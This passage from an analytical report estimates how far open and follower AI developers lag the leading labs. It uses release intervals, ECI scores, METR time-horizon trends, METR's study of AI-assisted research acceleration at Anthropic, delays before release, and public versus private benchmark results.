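Outside the two leading labs, the evidence for faster releases is mixed. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 91 days after Grok 3. The next three models to improve on their predecessors came after gaps of 223, 141 and 35 days, which are too irregular to call a trend. Segreto and SwiftAlerts both say Meta has released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025. But Epoch AI's data include Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026 with a score of 152.6, and two updates to it in July and August. Three releases in four months after a year without any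 could be the start of a faster schedule, but it is too early to tell.

Google's release record can be read two ways. The gaps between its Pro models were 232 days, then 93, then at least 175. Counting Flash models too, it made a significant release roughly every two months from November 2025, though the new model was not always better. Segreto, who also counts models outside the Pro line, found that Google's average gap between releases widened in 2026.

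Even the leading labs release models at an uneven pace. Constellation Research noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace by September. OpenAI had released only one main model since April, while Anthropic had released three. By mid-November the two labs' totals were equal again. An average over a few months is therefore a poor basis for claims about which lab is accelerating.

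A faster schedule also doesn't show why a lab is faster. SwiftAlerts lists more funding, better management and a decision to release more often as alternatives to Mollick's explanation.

### How long the best model stays the best

Another measure is how often the top model changes, regardless of which lab made it. Epoch AI measured how long each leading model kept the highest ECI score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models took the lead between then and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads was o1's, at 98 days.

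When each leader stays ahead for seven weeks, a four-month lag spans two or three changes of leader, whereas the same lag spanned none during most of GPT-4's time in the lead.

However, the leads measured by this statistic get shorter both when labs release more often and when more labs are able to compete. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* attributes GPT-4's long lead to the time other labs needed to match an exceptional model. Leads have shortened since then partly because rivals have arrived, which doesn't shorten any one lab's release interval.

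Epoch AI also counts any increase in score as a change of leader. In its September scores, Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, which is well within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by the same amount after 61 days. If GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro count as one model, they led for 103 days, until Gemini 3 Pro. The scores of o3 and o3-pro are less than half a point apart, and together they led for 113 days. So 2025 still had periods of more than three months when the frontier hardly moved, which the median of seven weeks does not show.

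Revisions to the index can even remove a model from the leaders. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model at its release according to the scores Epoch AI used in May 2026. By September, a new fit had lowered its score by two points, and it was no longer among the leaders.

### Smaller steps and new names

The main objection to the whole view is that labs release more often partly because they put less into each release. OpenAI's releases between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 support the objection. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, they changed the ECI by these amounts:

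| Model | ECI score | Change from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.1 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | +2.1 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 account for most of the progress among the main models. GPT-5.1 brought no measurable gain. GPT-5.4's gain looks small partly because the list includes GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out four weeks earlier with almost the same score. Compared with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 gained 2.4 points.

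The four steps between main models average 2.1 points, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart, nearly 12 times as far. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the benchmarks that people cared about at the time. Anyone who judges the size of a generation by those models will badly overestimate how far behind a follower is when it trails by three generations in 2026.

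Kimi K2.6 trailed by 153 days at release. The table divides that lag by OpenAI's average interval between generations under each of four counting rules, to show how much the number of generations depends on the rule.

| What counts as a generation | Steps from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | Average interval | Generations in 153 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every new version number, including GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 | 52 days | 3.0 |
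| Main models only | 4 | 65 days | 2.4 |
| Rises of at least three ECI points | 2 | 130 days | 1.2 |
| A new whole number (GPT-5 to GPT-6) | 0 | 392 days | 0.4 |

The last rule is the strictest, and labs encourage it. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* has the subtitle "A new generation of intelligence". OpenAI has sped up by this rule too. GPT-4 came 1,020 days after GPT-3, GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 392 days after GPT-5.

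The other labs show no such pattern. Anthropic took 233 days to go from Claude 2 to Claude 3, then 448 to Claude 4 and 383 to the first Claude 5 model. Google started its second and third Gemini series about a year apart. If each new whole version number counts as a generation, the same lag now spans more generations at OpenAI but not at the other labs. This rule has an obvious weakness, since companies can number their models however they like.

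Counting only large steps is better, because it ties each generation to a measured gain. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which gained at least three points over GPT-5, after 126 days, and GPT-5.5, which gained at least three more, after another 133. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.4 points in the September scores, so it doesn't count as a new generation. Tunguz applied a similar rule to the best model from any lab, using the Intelligence Index, and found gains of three points or more about every three and a half months. Points on the two indices are different units, so the similar results are partly luck.

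On the three-point rule, OpenAI went 18 months without a large step after GPT-4. The first o1 models ended that wait in September 2024, and two more large steps followed within seven months. GPT-5 itself fell just short, with a gain of 2.9 points over o3 in the September scores. Large steps have therefore come much more often since late 2024 than before, but they came no faster in 2026 than in the winter of 2024–25. (A rule that excludes GPT-5 by a tenth of a point also shows how arbitrary any threshold is.)

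There is a deeper problem with this rule for anyone who wants to defend the view. If every generation is worth s points, the number of generations in a lag of L months is

generations = (r × L) / s,

where r is the frontier's growth in points per month. The release interval has dropped out. The number of generations is now the capability gap in other units, so an eight-point gap is 2.7 generations of three points each. It can rise only if r or L rises. Counting large steps answers the objection about small releases, but it does so by turning a claim about release schedules into a claim about the growth of capability.

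The two claims differ only if releases can matter even when they add little capability, and sometimes they do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also cut the price per token by 20%. The ECI doesn't measure cost, so it wouldn't capture most of that improvement, but a follower that sells cheap models would notice it immediately.

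### Why eight points can mean four months or eight and a half

Epoch AI compares its eight-point gap between open and closed models to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out 259 days (about eight and a half months) apart, but the average lag in the same analysis is four months, so the comparison and the average seem inconsistent.

Both are right, and most of the difference comes from a period when the frontier barely moved. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the best score rose by only about half a point until Gemini 3 Pro was released on 18 November. Nearly all of the rise to GPT-5.5 came in the 156 days after that. The 259 days between the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 releases include the flat period, but a lag doesn't, because a follower level with GPT-5 only starts to fall behind when the frontier moves beyond that level.

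Take an imaginary open model that scored exactly 150 on 23 April 2026, the day GPT-5.5 came out. It trails GPT-5.5 by 8.2 points however one measures the lag. But the lag can start on any of four dates:

| The lag starts with the release of | Date | Lag on 23 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, the model it has matched | 7 August 2025 | 259 days |
| GPT-5 Pro, the first to score higher | 7 October 2025 | 198 days |
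| Gemini 3 Pro, if GPT-5 Pro counts as level | 18 November 2025 | 156 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, if Gemini 3 Pro counts as level too | 11 December 2025 | 133 days |

The strict rule, which gave Epoch AI an average of six months, corresponds to the second row. The lenient rule starts the lag at one of the later rows, which gives four or five months. Epoch AI's averages cover real open models over five months, while the table covers one model on one day, but the same two causes apply to both.

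This could lead readers to convert the wrong figure into generations. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 suggests that open models were four main releases behind OpenAI. At one release every 65 days, a four-month lag is fewer than two releases and a six-month lag is nearly three. On 28 May, the last day of the analysis, the best open model was still Kimi K2.6, and three of OpenAI's main models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, scored higher. The count of four also includes GPT-5.1, which was no better than GPT-5 and which Kimi K2.6 had already beaten.

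The GPT-5 comparison therefore gives a fair idea of the size of the capability gap, but it is a poor guide to how far the open models were behind the frontier in time or in number of releases.

### The count in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed by 93 days, counted from the release of Fable 5.1. OpenAI had since made two main releases, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic had made one, Fable 5.2. In April, Kimi K2.6's lag had spanned three main releases from each lab. The labs had kept up their pace, so the December lag spanned fewer releases because it was shorter.

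Measured in OpenAI or Anthropic releases, the same lag spans more generations now than it did a few years ago, but followers do not keep falling further behind in generations. At the release intervals of 2023 and 2024, a 93-day lag would have covered less than half of OpenAI's average interval and about three quarters of Anthropic's. Both labs have recently averaged 67 days between releases, so the same lag now covers 1.4 intervals. A month of lag therefore spans about three times as many OpenAI releases as it did then, and nearly twice as many Anthropic releases. The record doesn't support any such figure for Google, xAI or Meta.

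This is a real change for anyone who has to respond to each release, for instance by testing it or matching its price. Determining whether the frontier also gains more capability in each month of lag requires scores rather than release dates.

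## The view that the same lag now hides more capability

If frontier capability now grows more per month than it used to, a four-month lag in late 2026 means a larger capability gap than the same lag did two years earlier, regardless of how often developers release models.

The argument that the same lag now means a larger capability gap rests mainly on two METR publications from November 2026. In the first, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In the second, it found that the time horizons of frontier models were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months in its first study. Neither publication covers follower developers, so the conclusion that the gap has grown holds only if their lag stays the same.

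### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to the summary Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys.

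METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement behind this view is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses both internal and public benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models have gained points almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's best estimate is a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

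When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A lag compares a follower with the whole frontier, so the 1.4 deserves at least as much weight here as the 1.9, which compares Anthropic with its own past.

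According to METR's summary, the estimate may be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which makes any later pace look fast. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and because AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Most METR staff on the project came to believe in the doubling, but they disagreed among themselves and were less sure that it extended to broader, vaguer tasks.

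### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. At that share, if the pace has doubled, other causes alone would have raised it to about 1.2 times the old rate. METR stresses that the share is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

The cause of the acceleration matters for the lag because a new training method raises the rate of progress once, while AI assistance can raise it again with each better model. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted so long. METR is also confident that Anthropic did not simply start scaling up its training compute faster. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an analysis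 by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding is compatible with METR's view, since a lab also spends money on staff, data and experiments.

Anthropic's employees report far larger effects than METR's estimate. According to the Indian Express, users of the best internal model estimate that they are around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that in February the median researcher claimed a factor of two with Claude Opus 4.6. Todd already doubted such figures then, because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. If a company's staff really did 12 times as much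 research but its models improved only twice as fast, it would have to be losing most of that work, for example because staff were waiting for computing power to run experiments. Exaggeration probably explains part of the difference too.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the confidential details it cut could help competitors move faster. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

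Still, the study is stronger evidence than a company's own claims. METR staff did not expect to find a large acceleration, because research usually yields diminishing returns. They also contradicted Anthropic, finding that its public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

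### What a shorter doubling time does to the gap

METR's second publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers public models from all the leading labs. It reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks now double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, which METR says it needed because its old set gave unreliable readings above 16 hours.

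METR's first study, from March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months, which METR later recalculated as 196 days. The table gives the ratio of the frontier's horizon to the follower's, 2^(lag / doubling time), for three lags. It also includes an intermediate doubling time of four months for comparison.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
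|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 | 1.68 | 1.78 |
| 4 months | 1.49 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| 7 months | 2.00 | 3.36 | 3.85 |

At the old pace, a model four months behind could handle tasks about two-thirds as long as the leader's. At the new pace, it can handle tasks less than half as long. To stay at about two-thirds, the follower would have to cut its lag from four months to two.

The change looks even larger in hours. When the frontier was at one hour and doubled every seven months, a four-month lag left the follower at about 40 minutes. Now that the frontier is at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the same lag leaves the follower at about twelve and a half hours, and a seven-month lag leaves it at seven hours.

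The contrast between doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months overstates how much has changed recently. The seven-month figure is an average over models from 2019 to 2025, and horizons were already growing faster than that by 2024. METR mentioned in its first study that the doubling time might have dropped to between three and five months, but it had only six models from that period. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months, which fits the chart's later years but not the whole period. With a four-month lag, shortening the doubling time from seven months to four raises the ratio from 1.49 to 2.00, and shortening it from four to 3.6 adds only another 0.16.

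The doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the same 10% margin applies to the 3.6-month doubling time, a four-month lag gives a horizon ratio between 2.0 and 2.4.

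METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could still bias the trend by making those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. Measured human times are also scarce for long tasks. In the task set it introduced in January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The resulting uncertainty for a single model can be huge. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours.

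*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models and found that doublings of the time horizon do not all take the same amount of progress. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

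This supports the view that the gap has grown. Leading models crossed the easy stretch during 2024, so part of that year's rapid growth in horizons took relatively little gain in ability. Their horizons passed 30 minutes around the end of the year and have kept doubling at least as fast since then, although each doubling has become harder. A twofold gap between horizons of 12 and 24 hours should also reflect a larger difference in ability than one between horizons of five and ten minutes.

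### The same comparison in index points

Time horizons cover mostly software tasks, but the ECI covers more kinds of work and also shows an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI tested four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well on each measure, so Epoch AI did not settle on an exact rate.

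The table below gives rough growth rates, calculated from the scores of leading models at the start and end of each period. The last column shows the capability gap a four-month lag would produce if the frontier advanced at that rate.

| Measure and period | Points per month | Gap at a four-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (March 2023 to June 2024) | 0.3 | 1 point |
| ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 (June 2024 to August 2025) | 1.5 | 6 points |
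| ECI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (August 2025 to April 2026) | 1.1 | 4 points |
| AECI, before October 2025 | 1.3 | 5 points |
| AECI, since October 2025 | 2.4 | 10 points |

The last row uses the trend of 29 AECI points a year that *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives for METR's graph. The row above it uses that trend divided by METR's factor of 1.9. Points on the two indices are not quite the same unit, so the last two rows are best compared with each other.

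The first row makes the acceleration of 2024 look about fivefold. Much of that is due to GPT-4, which was so far ahead when it came out that the best score hardly rose for a year. A line fitted through all the leading models puts the acceleration at about twofold. The public scores show no further acceleration from then up to April 2026, and if anything they rose more slowly in the months after GPT-5 than in the months before it.

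Time horizons give a similar result. At five ECI points per doubling, a doubling time of 3.6 months equals 1.4 points a month, close to the rate between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while a doubling time of seven months equals 0.7 points a month. So on both public measures, a month of lag represents about twice as much capability as it did before 2024. Only the AECI suggests that it has doubled again since.

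Direct measurements of the gap don't show a second doubling either. Epoch AI estimated the average gap between open and closed models at seven points in October 2025 and eight in May 2026, which are too close to tell apart. But most of the progress METR examined at Anthropic came after May or had not reached the public, so the estimates are a weak test of the second acceleration.

### One jump or a lasting change of pace

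The public record also fits a different account, in which Anthropic made one large jump by introducing a new class of model while its older line carried on as before. Anthropic calculated that its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year. In the spring of 2026, it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a family of models above its Opus line. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, was one point above the trend, which is within the usual error.

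A one-time jump at the frontier widens a follower's capability gap temporarily, while a lasting acceleration widens it for as long as the faster pace continues. At 13.6 points a year, a follower four months behind trails by about 4.5 points. If the frontier jumps by 5.8 points and then returns to its old pace, the gap immediately rises to 10.3 points. Four months later the follower makes the same jump, since its lag has not changed, and the gap returns to 4.5. If the frontier instead speeds up by a factor of 1.9, the gap grows to 8.6 points over four months and stays there, which is smaller than the gap just after a jump.

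Mowshowitz thinks one could reasonably argue for a single jump from the public models alone, but that METR's study has ruled it out. The study included three newer models that Anthropic had not released, and their scores continued to rise faster than the old trend. Including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

dprkay refitted METR's graph in several ways and reached a position in between. A jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, matches the data quite well. With a four-month lag, the lasting part of the gap would then be about 7.4 points. dprkay also noticed that two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones and scores within 1.7 points of them, and took them to be versions of the same models. If so, the recent trend rests on fewer independent results than the number of dots suggests.

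The blogger nostalgebraist raised a more serious challenge in November 2026, breaking the ECI record down by lab in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 doubling of the frontier's growth rate came from OpenAI, whose own rate doubled as reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor. That change is visible in public scores, without counting any internal models.

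On this reading, Anthropic adopted large-scale training of reasoning models a year later than OpenAI and got the same benefit. Each lab sped up once, but the frontier did not speed up twice, so it is not moving four times as fast as in 2023. Anthropic was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either acceleration and still is after both, so the frontier sped up a little more when Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI.

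This would explain three observations that a doubling of the whole frontier's pace doesn't. The public ECI shows no second acceleration up to April 2026, the time-horizon trend has quickened only slightly since 2024, and METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. METR also names Anthropic's slow start as a reason for caution. However, METR had far more evidence than outsiders, including some it could not publish, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The first acceleration is well established. The second is likely for Anthropic, but for the frontier as a whole it is probably well below a factor of two.

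### Whether followers speed up too

Followers may also be getting faster. Mozilla's trend lines, for example, had open models' horizons doubling faster than those of closed ones.

However, a follower that only matches the leader's acceleration still ends up with a larger capability gap. If the frontier doubles its pace and the follower stays four months behind, the follower also doubles its pace four months later, but its capability gap is then twice what it was. To keep the gap from growing, the follower has to shorten its lag. Mozilla's rates would achieve this if they lasted.

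The evidence from single models is mixed. Kimi K3 was on the existing ECI trend for Chinese models, so the trend had not steepened by July 2026. On a different index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag at release of the models Raschka listed. Neither result shows whether followers as a group have accelerated.

### What a ratio of horizons is worth in practice

Doubling a model's horizon less than doubles its usefulness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports how often coding agents succeeded on its researchers' own tasks. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, so doubling the length of the task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points. Suppose a follower has half the leader's horizon and its success rate falls with task length in the same way. On the two-to-four-hour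 tasks, the follower would succeed about 35% of the time, compared with 46% for the leader. That is a real disadvantage, but the leader would complete only about 1.3 times as many of these tasks.

How much this matters depends on the work. On tasks that take a few minutes, both models may succeed nearly every time, and the follower, if cheaper, would be the better choice. On a 20-hour task that cannot be split up, the difference may determine whether an AI model is worth trying at all.

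Horizons are also based on unusually tidy tasks. METR designs most of its tasks to be self-contained and scores them automatically. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts with internal data from Google and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, he estimates that AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for faulty or ambiguous tasks. Estimates that convert ECI scores into horizons are 41 and 33 times as high, respectively.

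A constant error of that size would cancel out of the ratio between leader and follower. Growth matters more, and Naam argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon has grown much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart. Whether it has seems to depend on the success rate used. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to those figures puts the 50% horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The curve is also flatter in October, so the 80% horizon grew much less. This estimate is crude, with only two points for each month, but it suggests that the frontier is improving quickly on real research work while becoming reliable much more slowly. If so, a buyer who needs reliability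 would see a smaller gap than the 50% horizons suggest.

The gap also varies by kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Where even the best models fail, a follower's models can't be much worse, so faster growth on checkable tasks has not yet opened a gap there.

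### Data that would separate these readings

Scores for the next few public models on a fixed index would help to distinguish a single jump from a lasting acceleration. Anthropic's old trend and the newer one of 29 points a year diverge by about 1.3 points a month. The uncertainty interval around an ECI score is about ten points wide, so the trends take roughly four months to differ by even half that. Scores for several models released over most of a year would give a clearer answer than the score for one model.

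Analysts would need the same internal data from OpenAI and Google that METR had from Anthropic to test nostalgebraist's explanation. If AI assistance is the main cause of the acceleration, labs that use AI heavily should all have sped up again during 2026. If Anthropic was catching up on reasoning models, OpenAI's growth should have stayed near the rate it reached in 2024. Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis of its progress, which may show how much of the acceleration came before its staff had strong AI assistance.

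The most useful measurement for followers would be the horizons of several successive open models on METR's new tasks. METR has tested only some open models. Because its tasks are private, before testing each open model it must find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data. The evaluation then takes at least one to two weeks. A series of such results would show whether open models' horizons also double every 3.6 months, without the problem of developers tuning their models to public tests.

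None of these would show how much the gap matters to a user. To measure that, someone would have to give a leading model and an open one the same real work and publish their success rates by length and type of task, as OpenAI has done for its own agents.

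## The view that public releases understate the lead

Almost every published estimate of the lag measures the time between release dates, using scores that come mostly from public tests. Some analysts think both practices make followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI accepts that either could make its four-month estimate too low, because leading labs do not always release their most capable models and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

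Delayed releases and benchmarks that make followers look better than they are can each occur without the other. For example, a lab can take months to release a finished model even if every benchmark is fair.

### From release dates to finishing dates

Suppose a leading lab finishes a model and holds it for h_L months before release. A follower later finishes an equally capable model and holds it for h_F months. The public lag is the time between the two releases, so moving each release back to the day the lab finished the model gives

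true lag = public lag + h_L − h_F.

If both labs hold their models for three months before release, the gap between their release dates equals the true lag. If the leader holds its model for three months and the follower for two weeks, the true lag is two and a half months longer than the gap between release dates.

The newsletter ChinaTalk uses this reasoning to add two months to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI found for Chinese models, for a total of nine. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is evidence that Chinese labs rush theirs out. The two months are the writer's personal estimate. Nathan Lambert had made a similar guess in November 2025, in Interconnects' *5 Thoughts on Kimi K2 Thinking*. He thought Chinese labs released models much faster than American ones, with Anthropic the slowest, sometimes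 taking months, and OpenAI somewhere in between.

A few well-known models provide firmer evidence. According to SemiAnalysis, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) cites the safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which shows that Anthropic's staff had access to the model from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and the public got a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after staff gained access to Mythos Preview.

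These intervals overstate how long finished models waited for release. Buck and Anders count GPT-4's seven months from the end of pretraining, when much of the work of making it a usable product remained. They count o1's ten months from the first reports of the research project behind it, which may not have had o1's abilities yet. And scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview and given extra safety training. If so, Anthropic must have spent part of the 105 days making it. Followers have to do such work too, so if the leader's delay is measured from the end of pretraining, the follower's must be as well, and h_F is then no longer close to zero.

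It is also unclear whether labs now hold models for longer. Buck and Anders, writing while Mythos was still unreleased, thought competition had pushed labs to release models fairly quickly after training and testing them. They expected this to reverse if one company pulled well ahead. SemiAnalysis argues that long delays are not new, because Anthropic waited only about half as long with Mythos as OpenAI did with GPT-4, even if Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February.

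If holding times have fallen since GPT-4, correcting for them makes followers' progress look larger. DeepSeek-V2 came out 14 months after GPT-4's release and 21 months after GPT-4 finished pretraining. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind by release dates, or seven with ChinaTalk's two months added. Between those two models, the lag fell by nine months by release dates and by 14 months after the correction. The corrected figures do not subtract the time DeepSeek and Moonshot took to release their own models.

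However, releases now face new sources of delay. *Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that Anthropic's leaders restricted Mythos out of a sincere concern for safety, and that doing so cost the company revenue, damaged its reputation and put it in conflict with the government. The government then became a cause of delay itself, one that competition can't shorten. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, the model's potential for cyberattacks drove the White House to set up what amounts to a preapproval regime for frontier models.

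### How a public lag can shrink when nobody has caught up

The formula can be turned round:

public lag = true lag − h_L + h_F.

Here is what happens to a follower whose true lag is always eight months.

| Case | True lag | Leader holds for | Follower holds for | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both release quickly | 8 months | 1 month | 1 month | 8 months |
| The leader starts to hold models back | 8 months | 4 months | 1 month | 5 months |
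| The follower does the same | 8 months | 4 months | 4 months | 8 months |

In the second case, the public lag shrinks by three months even though the follower has gained no ground. The third case could happen if Beijing reacted to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos as Washington did to the original.

scaling01 believes that something like the second case explains why Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to have caught up in July 2026. On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the legal position of models with dangerous cyber and biological abilities was uncertain.

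Delaying a model's release affects a follower's measured lag only if that model was the first to pass the follower's level. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score of 155.5 falls between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, 133 days before Kimi K3's launch. Nine days before that release, Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally, which scaling01 estimates at 161. As a rough estimate, counting from that internal use adds only nine days to the lag.

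The correction is larger if we use Kimi K3's score of 157.3 from Epoch AI's September data. On that score, the first main model to beat it was GPT-5.5, released 84 days before Kimi K3. Counting from Mythos Preview's first internal use instead makes the lag 142 days. The extra 58 days are close to ChinaTalk's two months, though this is only one model, and the time Moonshot held Kimi K3 before release still has to be subtracted. The correction grows as a follower approaches the public frontier, because the models that labs are holding back score just above that frontier.

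scaling01 also made a claim that later releases could test. If Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, the argument went, nobody would be talking about Chinese models catching up. Both came out in the first days of September. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 after 64 days, whereas Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind at its release. On that index, at least, the new American models did not restore a long lead.

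Lambert asks whether models that nobody outside the labs can use matter at all. They don't matter to a customer choosing between products, for whom the lag between public releases is the right measure. But the labs' own researchers use these models, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that this speeds up work on the next ones.

### Public and private tests

A developer can raise its model's score on a public benchmark without making the model better at much else. It may train on the questions by accident, or it may build training exercises that closely mimic the tasks, which SemiAnalysis says is easy. Private benchmarks make both harder because their makers keep the questions secret.

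In May 2026, the researchers who run the private benchmark WeirdML compared open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. They divided each benchmark into thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open model did. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, and each counts as a lag of 4.3 months.

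Based on about 110 such crossings, the estimated lag was eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six months on public ones. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since.

The method tends to give long lags because a strong new open model may cross several thresholds at once, including some that closed models passed long before. All of them count towards the lag on that date. One result puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind for this reason, although the researchers say the model was closer to the frontier than that. They treated public and private benchmarks alike, so this bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the lags on the two.

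Other causes might explain the gap on private benchmarks. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have helped closed models score higher on it. The private sample is also effectively smaller than eight benchmarks, because FrontierMath and ARC-AGI each supply two of them.

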